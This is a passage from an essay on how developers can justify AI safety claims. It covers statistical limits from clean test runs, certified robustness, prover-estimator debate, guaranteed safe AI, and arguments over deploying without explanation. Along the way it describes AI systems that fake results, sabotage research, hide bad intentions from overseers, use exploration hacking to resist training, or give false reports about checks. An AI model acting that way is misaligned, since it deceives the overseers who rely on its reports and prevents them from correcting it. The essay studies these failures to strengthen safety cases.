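The scope should name the model, the tools, the standing instructions and the kinds of task. The developer can then draw test tasks at random from the tasks in scope, preferably using records of a small trial with real customers. Software should turn away tasks outside the scope or send them to a person. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, likewise recommends mapping what developers can and cannot measure.

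Test results also need better probabilistic measures, which many benchmarks lack. The review by Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0 per cent of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A developer who finds no false reports in 10,000 tasks should report a rate of "at most 3 in 10,000, with 95 per cent confidence, for tasks of this kind". If the test covered ten kinds of task with 1,000 examples each, the developer should also give the limit for each kind, which is 3 in 1,000, because a customer may set only one kind of task.

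Another team should replicate the result with its own tasks and its own checking, since repeating the original test would repeat its mistakes. The team should also repeat the fine-tuning from the start, and on other models, because the 10,000 tasks are a large sample of one model's behaviour but only one trial of the method. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, starting from a uniform prior, a method that has succeeded in all of n projects has an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of succeeding in the next. After one success the chance is two thirds, and after eight it is 90 per cent. Even this assumes that the next model is similar to the earlier ones.

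The margin should depend on how much harm a false report could do. If customers can tolerate one false report in 1,000, a limit of 3 in 10,000 leaves a margin of just over a factor of 3. This may be too small when the developer is unsure that the test tasks represent real use. Elicitation probabilities can show whether the model came close to failing on some tasks. Developers can also leave a margin by relying less on the model. Littlewood and Strigini describe guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Engineers who needed a safer plant had to add separate protection. Similarly, a customer could use a simple program to check any report against the log before basing a dangerous decision on it.

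Checks after release take time to find a problem. Suppose the true failure rate is 3 in 10,000 and staff check 1,000 randomly chosen reports a day. They would need about ten days to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one. In that time, the model would make about 300,000 false reports if it did 100 million tasks a day, but about 30 if the developer began with 10,000 tasks a day. This is a strong reason to release the model gradually and increase its use only after the checks at each stage find no problems. Kalra and Paddock similarly recommend that regulations for self-driving cars be designed from the start to change as evidence accumulates.

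A developer should test again after retraining the model, changing its tools or standing instructions, seeing any sign that it recognises tests, or confirming a false report. One false report among the 10,000 tasks would have raised the limit to about 4.7 in 10,000, and its cause might affect many other tasks. After retraining, the count of clean tasks should restart from zero unless the developer has good evidence that the change could not have affected the reports. Without such evidence, a developer who retrains the model every week would need 10,000 newly checked tasks every week to keep making the same claim.

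## What a theoretical claim must show

A developer who retrains a model every week would like to avoid checking 10,000 new reports each time. A theory showing that retraining cannot affect the reports could make this possible, because it would cover models that nobody has tested. But a false theory can do a lot of damage, because people may not discover the mistake until an untested model fails.

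### Five tests

Suppose a theorist offers the developer a theorem that any model trained with the fine-tuning method will report falsely on at most one task in a million. The developer should ask for five things before relying on the theorem.

- The derivation is correct. One mistaken step can make a theorem false.
- The assumptions hold in the real system. The theorem might assume, for instance, that the log of the model's actions is always complete.
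- The property proved is the property wanted. The theorist may have proved that reports agree with the log, whereas customers want reports that agree with what happened.
- The bound is tight enough to matter. A proof that the model reports falsely on at most 40 per cent of tasks could be correct but useless.
- The theory has made risky predictions that came true.

Other mathematicians and proof-checking programs can verify the derivation, but somebody still has to examine the real system to find out whether the assumptions hold and the predictions come true.

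### Risky predictions

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that a successful prediction counts in a theory's favour only if it could easily have been wrong. His best-known example was Einstein's calculation of how much the sun's gravity bends starlight, which astronomers tested during the eclipse of 1919. If the stars had not appeared to shift by about that amount, the result would have counted heavily against Einstein's theory. Popper contrasted this with Alfred Adler's psychology, which he thought could explain any behaviour, so that explaining the behaviour that occurred was no evidence for it.

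Deborah Mayo, an American philosopher of statistics, has developed this idea into an account of severe testing. A claim passes a severe test if the result agrees with it and would very probably have agreed less well if the claim were false. Popper denied that surviving tests gives us a reason to expect a theory to succeed in future. Mayo thinks passing a severe test does provide evidence for a claim, and she must be right if developers are to rely on a theory because it passed such tests.

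The same data can test one claim severely and another hardly at all. The 10,000 clean reports are a severe test of the claim that the rate of false reports on tasks of the same kind is below 3 in 10,000, because a higher rate would very probably have produced at least one false report. They are a poor test of the claim that the rate is below one in a million, because a model with a rate of one in 100,000 would produce 10,000 clean reports 90 per cent of the time. They do not test the explanation that the model compares its reports with the log, because brevity would explain the clean reports just as well. Deleting the log would test that explanation severely.

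### A theory in the wind tunnel

In his 2001 lecture on how research engineers assess theories, Vincenti described a risky prediction that failed. In 1946, Allen Puckett of the California Institute of Technology published calculations of the drag on triangular wings at supersonic speeds. The wings were thickest along a ridge that ran from side to side, and Puckett predicted that moving the ridge far enough forward would greatly reduce the drag. He had treated the air as frictionless.

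Vincenti ran a supersonic wind tunnel at the Ames laboratory in California. His team built one wing with the ridge halfway back and another with it only 20 per cent of the way back, and tested them at 1.53 times the speed of sound. They expected both wings to have more drag than Puckett had calculated, because real air has friction. To their surprise, the wing with the forward ridge had more drag than the other, although the theory had predicted less.

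They suspected friction, which is much greater where the air next to a wing is turbulent than where it flows smoothly. To see which parts of the wings had turbulent flow, they adapted a British technique. They coated the wings with a mixture that was mainly glycerin, which dries faster under turbulent air, and ran the tunnel for up to 20 minutes. Then they dusted the wings with talcum powder, which stuck to the parts that were still wet. The air flowed smoothly over about three quarters of the wing with the central ridge, but over only a quarter of the wing with the forward ridge. The forward ridge made the air pressure rise over a larger part of the wing, which lowered the drag due to pressure but also made the flow turbulent.

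Puckett's mathematics may have been faultless, but he calculated only the drag due to pressure. A designer needs to know the total drag, and the change that reduced pressure drag increased total drag. A test of a single wing might not have revealed this, because everyone expected the measured drag to be higher than the calculated value. Comparing two wings was a more severe test because the theory predicted which would perform better, and that prediction could be wrong.

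### A certificate for image classifiers

An attacker can make an image classifier give the wrong answer by altering a photograph too slightly for anyone to notice. Researchers proposed many defences against this, but stronger attacks broke most of them. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a guarantee for a method that can use any classifier. The method makes many copies of the photograph, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and gives the most common answer.

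Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability of the most common answer and pB the probability of the runner-up. The final answer stays the same for any change to the photograph that is smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1, then

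R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

An attacker could change 100 pixel values by 0.06 each without affecting the answer.

The proof considers the worst possible case. Altering the photograph shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose the most from a shift of size s, given that it answers A for a share pA of the original cloud. If there are only two possible answers, that classifier's share of A falls to

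Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − s/σ)

In the example, a shift of 0.3 reduces A's share from 90 to 75 per cent. At 0.64 it falls to 50 per cent and A loses its majority. Any other classifier with the same pA gives A at least as large a share after the same shift.

The theorem assumes nothing about how the classifier works, which is a great strength because nobody knows which mathematical assumptions large neural networks satisfy. But it requires pA and pB, which the software can only estimate by sampling. If 100 noisy copies all produce the answer A, we can be 95 per cent confident that pA is at least 97 per cent, which gives an R of about 0.94. If 10,000 copies all produced A, R would be about 1.7. So the certificate depends on a record of results, much as the claim about clean reports does. That record is very good, however, because the software generates the noise itself and can make the samples random and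 independent.

A certificate shows that small changes to the input will not change the answer, but the answer may still be wrong. The certificate's measure of a small change also does not always match what people see. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 values. Brightening each value by one step out of 255 would be invisible, but by this measure it is a change of about 1.5, more than twice the radius in the example. The classifier would almost certainly still recognise the picture, but the certificate does not cover a change of that size. Turning the photograph a few degrees is usually a much larger change.

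Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from pA, pB and σ alone. Their bound is therefore tight, but it may still be too small to be useful. The table gives their results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Size of change | Correct, with a certificate | Correct, on unaltered photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
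| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the photographs harder to recognise. These figures are from 2019. By 2022, Carlini and co-workers had raised the certified share to 71 per cent for changes of 0.5 by using an image generator to remove the noise before classification. Their guarantee still covered only small changes in pixel values.

The certificate also implies that no attacker will ever find a change smaller than the certified radius that works, which is an unusually risky prediction. Without a proof, defenders could claim only that the known attacks had failed. In 2022, Voráček and Hein showed that the prediction could be false on a real computer, because the theorem assumes exact numbers and computers round them. In one of their examples, the certified radius was 1.26, but a change of 0.8 altered the answer.

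### Debate between AI systems

People who train advanced AI systems may have to judge work that is too long or difficult for them to check. Geoffrey Irving and co-workers proposed AI safety by debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a human judge decides who wins. If one system has written a large program, the other looks for a mistake in it. They narrow their disagreement to something like which version of a library the program uses, and the judge can check that without reading the rest of the program.

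A dishonest debater can exploit this narrowing with what researchers call an obfuscated argument. Suppose the debater claims that a very large number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. The debater divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The opponent can quickly test that the number is not prime, but finding a factor could take impractically long on any computer. The opponent therefore knows that at least one of the ten claims is false but not which one to challenge.

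*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules of debate so that the opponent does not have to find the mistake. One system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller ones, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover picks a claim whose probability it considers wrong and bets on whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that claim, and a human judges the last one. The prover's reward for a correct bet is larger when the estimate was further off.

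In the example, the estimator can give each range a 10 per cent chance of containing the factor. The prover does not know where the factor is either, so it will usually pick a range without one, and the estimate will be off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover tries the same trick again, the error falls to about 1 point. The prover therefore gains very little from obfuscation.

The main theorem has two parts. If certain assumptions hold, an honest prover can expect a reward of at least

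1/ρ^(d+1)

where d is the number of times the debaters divide a claim. And for every prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward to roughly this amount multiplied by the share of its answers that are correct. A prover that lies more often can therefore be made to earn less.

ρ measures how sensitive a conclusion is to errors in the smaller claims. If each claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. To overturn the majority, someone would have to discredit a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4. A proof with ten necessary steps has a ρ of 10, because one bad step invalidates it.

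Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the paper in June 2025. In their July 2026 revision, they reported that an earlier version had an error in the main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability, the condition that ρ measures. Three researchers found and corrected the error and are now co-authors. A developer who relied on the earlier version would have been relying on a false theorem from leading experts.

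The protocol makes three demanding assumptions: an honest prover can answer every smaller question it raises, its argument is stable, and the human judges the last claim correctly. The protocol rejects an unstable argument even if it is true, so a failure of the stability assumption makes the system less useful but not less safe. A failure of human judgement would be worse, because the protocol could then reward a false answer.

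Training must also find the right estimator. The theorem guarantees that one exists, but the proof's procedure for constructing it requires the true answers, so nobody can run it. The universal approximation theorem likewise guarantees that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it.

The conditions are hard to meet. If ρ is 4 and the debaters divide a claim five times, an honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/4⁶, or 1/4,096. For the theorem to guarantee wrong answers on fewer than 5 per cent of questions, the assumptions about stability and about the prover's knowledge must each hold for all but about 2.4 questions in a million. Training must also bring each system to within about 2.4 millionths of the best reward it could get. The proof's upper bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of about 170 billion. Much less might be enough in practice, but only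 experiments could provide evidence for that.

The protocol is still an improvement. If debaters divide each claim into ten and the opponent challenges claims at random, the opponent will find a single flaw five levels down only once in 100,000 debates. With the new rules and a ρ of 4, training should receive a useful signal after roughly 1,000 debates.

The theorem's central prediction is that training with these rules produces truthful answers, but this has not yet happened. In an early experiment on long multiple-choice questions, the training failed. The experimenters attributed the failure to a mismatch between the theorem's assumptions and how language models learn, not merely to scale.

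### From the theorem to a safety case

A theorem about debate is only one part of an argument for deploying a system. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out the rest of the argument. Working mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, they imagined an AI agent that does research for an AI company in an offline data centre and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. To show that the agent is safe enough, the company would have to defend four claims:

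- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game almost as well as possible.
- An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
- The share stays small while the company uses the agent.
- Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The theorem mainly supports the link between playing well and answering correctly. Experiments would have to show whether debate improves the agent's answers, whether training reliably reaches the best strategies, whether unstable and obfuscated arguments are common in practice, and how often human judges make systematic mistakes. Earlier experiments offer limited help, because most of them used simple forms of debate and a single set of reading questions. Debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but this result has not held when everyone has the same information.

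Buhl and colleagues left the evidence for some claims blank. They do not yet know how to show that arguments about AI research are stable. No one has a reliable way to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. They judge the argument "not strong with current techniques".

The theorem also concerns averages, as learning mechanics does. An agent with an average error rate of 1 per cent could do 99 jobs perfectly and sabotage every step of the hundredth. Buhl and colleagues deal with this partly by keeping the stakes low. The company would reset the data centre after each job, keep training the agent during use, and check each finished research paper in several further debates. These precautions seem sensible, but the theorem does not show they are sufficient.

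### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious programme aims to prove claims about an AI system's effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of safety-critical systems provide a guarantee with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

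For a self-driving car, the world model would include roads, weather and other drivers, and the specification would include rules against collisions. The verifier would show that the car obeys the rules in every situation the model allows. The developer could check the proof with confidence, because a program of a few hundred lines can check even a proof too long for any person to follow.

Writing the specification is harder. Engineers can define a collision, but there is no agreed mathematical definition of harmful advice from a chatbot. A developer could use a measurable proxy for harm, but this would invite reward hacking.

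The best-known objection is that a proof shows only that a system is safe in the world model, and no proof can show that the model matches the world. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of rules, and that even if they did, software could hardly obtain accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that some proposals require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". One of Dalrymple and colleagues' own examples, a system that screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences, would need a model of how molecular structure relates to disease.

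Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe in the model for n steps. The system will then be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is one in 10,000, the guarantee is about 90 per cent for 1,000 steps and 37 per cent for 10,000 steps. The model can also include a range of possible human actions without predicting which ones people will choose. The verifier must then show that the system is safe for all of them.

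This reply is reasonable, but somebody has to supply ε. If ε comes from comparing the model's predictions with events, the 3/n rule applies, and supporting a value of one in 10,000 takes 30,000 predictions without a mistake. The proof then has the same weaknesses as any other claim based on a track record, including the risk that future conditions will differ from past ones.

They also argue that an AI system could threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument seems weaker, because an AI system could know enough to carry out one harmful plan without anybody knowing enough to rule out every such plan. Its knowledge might also be in a form that people could not inspect.

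Their last reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They are right, and this is a real advantage, because regulators and critics can dispute an assumption that is written down. But a test on real tasks can catch problems that nobody thought to include in a model. If one in 1,000 customer logs is damaged, 10,000 randomly chosen tasks will include about ten damaged logs, even if the developer didn't know that logs could be damaged.

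Dalrymple and colleagues suggest supplementing the proof by monitoring the system in use for signs that the world model is wrong, and switching to a trustworthy backup if any appear. For a self-driving car, the backup has to bring the car safely to a stop, since turning off the controls would be dangerous. They also suggest making guarantees for a limited time, after which the system must pass verification again or shut down.

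The approach is most convincing for small components with simple specifications. The developer of the fine-tuning method cannot prove that the language model is honest, but could write a short program that deletes any claim about a check the log does not record. An engineer could prove that this program works regardless of how the model behaves. The program would protect customers from invented checks as long as the log was accurate.

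### A standard for theory-based claims

A developer who uses a theory to support a safety claim should publish:

- a proof that independent experts or a proof-checking program have verified, or, if the theory is not a theorem, the full argument and data
- a list of the assumptions, with measurements of how often each holds in the deployed system and an account of what happens when it fails
- a plain statement of what the theory establishes and how that differs from what users need
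- the bound as a number, calculated for the actual system
- at least one prediction made in advance that would probably have failed if the theory were false, together with the result

The developer should pay most attention to assumptions whose failure would be dangerous. If an unstable argument only causes a debate system to withhold an answer, occasional failures may be acceptable. But if an incomplete log lets false reports through, the developer needs to know how often logs are incomplete and to monitor them after release.

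A proof still needs tests, because its conclusion is only as reliable as its assumptions. Suppose a theorist proves that a model reports falsely on at most one task in a million when the log is complete. The developer checks the logs of 10,000 random tasks and finds them all complete, so up to 3 in 10,000 logs may still be incomplete. If the model could report falsely in all of those cases, the overall limit on false reports is about 3 in 10,000, which the developer could claim without the theorem.

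The theorem becomes valuable if the logs are easier to check than the reports. A program might compare a log with the computer's records in a fraction of a second. If it checked 300 million logs and found them all complete, the limit on the rate of incomplete logs would be one in 100 million, and the overall limit would be very close to the theorem's one in a million. The count would also carry over to a retrained model if the theorem covered that model and the log worked as before.

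The developer should still check some reports after each retraining. If the theorem applies, 10,000 tasks with complete logs have at most a 1 per cent chance of producing a false report. A single false report would therefore be strong evidence that the proof contains a mistake or that one of its other assumptions has failed.

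## The argument that explanation must come before deployment

A developer who finds a false report after releasing a model can usually withdraw the model and repair it. Some writers on AI safety think that this will not always be possible, and that somebody should therefore explain why a safety technique works before anyone relies on it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Deployment takes a technique outside its tested range, which is the set of systems, inputs and conditions that its results cover.
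2. Outside that range, good results are little evidence that the technique will work.
3. Only an explanation can justify extending the results beyond the range.
4. Some failures leave no chance to try again.

If the first three premises are true, a developer without an explanation does not know whether the technique will work once deployed. If the last premise is also true, deploying it to find out may be disastrous. The conclusion also needs the moral premise that nobody should take an unmeasured risk of an irreversible disaster. Most people would accept this, though a developer may answer that a less careful rival will take the risk anyway. The argument does not apply to a model that sorts holiday photographs, because its users can put up with mistakes while the developer corrects them.

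### Leaving the tested range

In 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They compare controlling such an AI to flying a difficult space mission. Adler's review of the book explains the comparison with the example of a Mars landing. Engineers can only approximate the Martian atmosphere in their tests, so the first full test is the landing itself.

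NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in this way in 1999. Investigators thought its software had probably mistaken the jolt of the landing legs unfolding for contact with the ground, and had switched off the engines about 40 metres up. According to Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), the components worked as their designers had planned, and the loss came from interactions between them that the designers had not foreseen.

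Most deployments are less abrupt than a landing on Mars. A developer can draw test tasks from real use, reject unfamiliar ones and release the model gradually, so nearly all of its work stays within the tested range. This is a good answer to the premise for many products, but some conditions exist only after deployment. Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about the point when an AI system could overpower its supervisors. Tests on a weaker system do not reproduce that condition, and nobody can safely reproduce it with a stronger one. The premise is true of some deployments, including the ones people fear most, but not of deployment in general.

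### A multiplication table that nobody understands

*AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026) makes the most detailed case for the premises about evidence. Worden imagines a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up answers in a very large table. Nobody knows where the entries came from. The program gives the right answer in 120 tests. Worden thinks this shows only that it works in those 120 cases, since any other entry might be wrong. People trust a pocket calculator because engineers know its method and can prove that the method works for any pair of numbers. Tests then only have to show that the calculator follows the method.

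Worden explains the difference by arguing that we have reason to believe a theory only if it accounts for more bits of data than it takes to state the theory. If the table covers all pairs of three-digit numbers, it has 900 × 900 = 810,000 entries. Each answer takes about 20 bits, so the table contains about 16 million bits. The 120 tests supply only 120 × 20 = 2,400 bits. If an engineer can state the rules of long multiplication in 1,000 bits, the tests give good support to those rules but almost none to the table.

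The tests can still provide evidence about the other entries. If the tester drew the 120 pairs at random from the 810,000, the 3/n limit applies, and the tester can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 2.5 per cent of the entries, or about 20,000, are wrong. The tester can conclude this without knowing anything about where the table came from.

Worden considers a statistical reply in a footnote. He says that the probability of a correct multiplier, before any test, is unknown and might be extremely small, so no finite number of successes will bring it near 1. Suppose the probability is one in a million, and that if the table is not perfect, 1 per cent of its entries are wrong. Each correct answer then multiplies the odds in favour of a perfect table by 1/0.99. After n correct answers the odds are about

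10⁻⁶ × (1/0.99)^n

The odds reach 19 to 1, or 95 per cent, after about 1,670 tests. So a finite number of tests is enough once somebody has fixed the starting probability and the alternative. But Worden could reply that nobody is justified in fixing them. If the alternative is a table with a single wrong entry, finding it would take so many random tests that the tester might as well check all 810,000 entries.

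Worden is therefore right that a sample cannot show that the table is perfect, but engineers seldom need perfection. He himself writes that a safety case consists of upper limits on risk, and a random sample provides such a limit.

His example is much more persuasive about uses that differ from the tests. If a customer uses a larger table to multiply six-digit numbers, 120 right answers for three-digit numbers put no limit on how often that table could be wrong, whereas the rules of long multiplication apply to numbers of either length. The argument for explanation needs only this weaker claim, since its second premise is about cases outside the tested range.

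Good results may also depend on caution that later disappears. Leveson (1994), in *High-pressure steam engines and computer software*, attributed the small number of computer-related accidents to restraint in letting computers control dangerous equipment. That record was poor evidence about what would happen once engineers became bolder.

### Whether a neural network can have a theory

Worden also argues that a large neural network cannot have a tractable theory. He thinks a theory of the network would be a catalogue of its billions of connection weights, and the only way to predict an output from the catalogue would be to run the network. Nobody could prove anything about its behaviour across a range of inputs, because a tiny change to an input might completely change the output. Further training would only make the theory more complicated. If he is right, and only an explanation supports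 extrapolation, no amount of research on these networks will meet the demand that explanation come before deployment.

But a complicated thing usually has a simpler theory than a list of its parts. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, yet a physicist can calculate its pressure from its density and temperature. Worden's own example is the steam locomotive, which is complicated but has the simple property that it almost always stays on its rails, so its engineers can ignore what it would do in a field or on a beach. Neural networks may also have such properties, however many weights they have. If a developer trained a network until it answered every question with "no", it would still have billions of weights, but the extra training would have made the theory of it simpler, because anyone could predict its answers.

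Mathematicians have also proved that networks have certain properties across whole ranges of inputs. In 2017, Katz and co-workers proved such properties for small networks, with about 300 neurons each, designed to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Cohen and colleagues devised a certificate for image classifiers that covers every sufficiently small change to a photograph and works with any network.

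These results refute the claim of impossibility, but they don't help much with a language model. Nobody in 2026 has a theory that predicts how such a model will behave on an unfamiliar kind of task. Somebody might discover one in ten years, but a developer who has to decide this year can't use it.

Worden accepts that a theory of the network may be unnecessary. Developers can enclose the network in a "sandbox", a controlling system that can veto what it does, and explain the two together. Engineers can then argue that the network's behavior does not matter as long as the outer system works. A scientist who checks everything a network proposes is one example of a sandbox, and the short program that deletes any claim missing from a model's log is a smaller one.

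In another example, he says that a self-driving taxi is safe if its expected safety is better than a human driver's and nobody can sabotage it. But people usually estimate a taxi's expected safety by counting crashes over many miles, which is extrapolation from a record. He can't consistently allow this for taxis and say elsewhere that a neural network that passes a test has passed only that test.

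Sandboxes are also much harder to build for some uses than for others. Worden points out that a chatbot can do harm by influencing what people believe and how they behave, so its sandbox would need a model of the human social world. He doubts that theories of society are precise enough to build one. Critics of guaranteed safe AI raise a similar objection about biology.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, rejects the premise that extrapolation needs an explanation. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Barak, 2025) argues that people already control companies and large programs without completely understanding them, by holding them to specifications, regulations and contracts. He suspects that the algorithms inside AI systems are so messy that any explanation simple enough for people to follow would be wrong too often. He thinks a developer who had to choose between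 an understandable explanation and a reliable system should choose the reliable system.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because managers know a great deal about people, and people fear dismissal and prison. With software, somebody wrote each part and usually knew what it was for. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Barak himself says that people still find new security holes in Microsoft Windows because no one fully understands it. The world tolerates these holes because Microsoft can usually fix them before they do too much damage. His examples show that people can manage without full understanding when they can correct their mistakes.

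### Failures without a second try

In most fields, engineers try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, thinks humanity will probably survive powerful AI if this loop works for AI too. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) therefore looks for ways the loop could fail. Two well-known ones are a sudden jump in what AI can do and a system that behaves well in order to deceive its makers. Wentworth thinks other failures are more likely.

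Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages. They soon find that the easiest way is to let the program fail silently. Customers have the same trouble as before, but the executive no longer hears about it. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback hides problems in the same way, because it rewards whatever looks good to the evaluators and so favours the faults they systematically overlook.

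People may also fail to look for the right problem. In another of his stories, someone asks an AI system for a cheap fusion generator, finds that it works perfectly and shares the plans. They never ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb, though the system would have said yes. Testing how well the generator worked would not have led them to ask.

In most of these stories, people could have repaired the design if they had noticed the fault. The fourth premise therefore covers more than fatal failures, because a developer may also get no second try when nobody recognises the first failure. The fine-tuning method could fail unnoticed in this way. If the developer trained the model by penalising reports that checkers had marked as false, the training may have removed only the falsehoods that checkers can spot. The same checkers would then have found nothing wrong in 10,000 reports.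 A developer who knew this about the training could predict where the remaining false reports would be without understanding the network's internals.

Wentworth's example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly while slowly poisoning people. He says that the harm was not obvious and that a test would have had to run for decades. But doctors had known for centuries that lead was a poison. Several workers died making the additive in 1924, and the following year Alice Hamilton, an expert in industrial disease, publicly warned against it. Experts had a good enough explanation of the danger before most of the harm occurred, but companies sold the petrol anyway. The example supports Wentworth's view that trial and error can be too slow, but it also shows that people may ignore an explanation they already have.

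Yudkowsky and Soares titled their chapter on how AI companies approach alignment "An Alchemy, Not a Science". According to *Resources for Chapter 11*, the book's online supplement, the chapter covers how ready the companies are to align a superintelligence and whether they can simply direct AI to solve the problem for them. Rahimi made the same comparison with alchemy in 2017, but he wanted better experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, because they think the first serious failure with one would kill everyone.

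Their critics say they have not established this. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book relies on vague theoretical arguments illustrated with parables instead of evidence. A review in Lawfare calls the central thesis unproven. The thesis depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The comparison with Mars doesn't settle any of these questions, because it shows only why testing in advance would be inadequate if the first failure were final.

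### Learning from deployment

AI companies mostly expect to have many tries at making AI safe. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) says the company once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single leap, so it treated its early models with great caution and at first held back GPT-2. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks the way to make each one safe is to learn from how people use the one before. The company calls this iterative deployment, and contrasts it with relying on "just theoretical principles".

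OpenAI qualifies its position by calling lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and by saying that it may restrict a model to trusted users or secure settings if the risks become unacceptable. In another essay, it says that it cannot assume machine intelligence will generalise from human principles as a person would. OpenAI therefore comes close to accepting that good results are weak evidence outside the tested range.

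MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. It argues that if there is a decent chance that superintelligence would cause human extinction, companies should not build it until they know how to prevent that. Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research, objected to the burden of proof in OpenAI's post. He thought it subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

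Barak's review of the book makes the fullest case for expecting more than one chance. He argues that AI systems improve unevenly and continuously, so there will be no single moment when a harmless assistant becomes able to destroy the world. Companies will give their systems longer and more responsible jobs, and if the systems tend to pursue goals of their own, this will cause larger and larger accidents. Researchers can see which safety methods keep working as models grow. They only ever have to go from the problems they have already faced to the next one, rather than straight from today's problems to a final one.

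One commenter on his essay replies that methods still have to generalise even if change is continuous. At some point, a failure kills the people who would have learned from it, and their methods have to work beyond that point however gradually they reach it. Another commenter describes how the evidence could run out much sooner. Suppose that AI systems can reliably hide bad intentions above a capability level X, but can take over only above a much higher level Y. Researchers can then catch and study only systems below X, but their methods have to work all the way to Y.

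Barak doubts that AI systems could hide their intentions so reliably. They would have to do it perfectly, over many generations and in many real jobs, while still making mistakes at everything else. This is a fair point, and companies have already had visible failures well short of catastrophe. OpenAI's *Research and releases* page, for instance, includes the company's findings on unauthorised activity by its models that affected Australian government websites. However, seeing a failure is only useful if people act on it, and Barak admits that we might explain the failures away and so waste every chance to learn from them.

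Learning from accidents also takes time. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* cites commercial aviation as a success, with about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. But the industry took 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre travelled about a hundredfold, and Barak does not think AI developers have that long.

Researchers may also be steadily improving the wrong thing. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* imagines engineers planning a Moon landing before anyone has invented metalworking. They have no theory of a material that could withstand burning rocket fuel, but they report good progress because they used to build their rockets of maple and now build them of oak. The comparison assumes that current safety methods are like wood, and Barak disputes this. Still, the engineers would report the same progress whether or not their material could ever work, and improving test scores might likewise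 fail to show whether a safety method can succeed.

Theory has the same problem, because a theorist who writes about superintelligence also has only observations from a world without it, and a theory that fits every existing system may fail for the next. Some people who accept Wentworth's account of the danger conclude that every plan involves extrapolation, so developers should extrapolate over shorter distances. Developers could make each model only slightly more capable than the last, use theories to predict what it will do, check the predictions, and deal with what they find before building the next. If the damage a failure can do doubles with every generation, a developer who jumps three generations at once risks a first failure eight times as bad as one today.

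This seems to be the best reply to the argument as a whole, because it reduces how much depends on any single explanation or test. Explanation is still needed, because on this view, ideally, nobody would train the next model until the current one was adequately aligned and its developers understood why. The approach also requires companies to go more slowly than their competitors might, which is more a political problem than a scientific one. It may not be enough. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a 2025 reply to Wentworth, asks whether developers could start with an AI system that mostly accepts correction and work carefully towards one that always does. Even this essay judges that trying to build such a superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail.

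### Steam boilers

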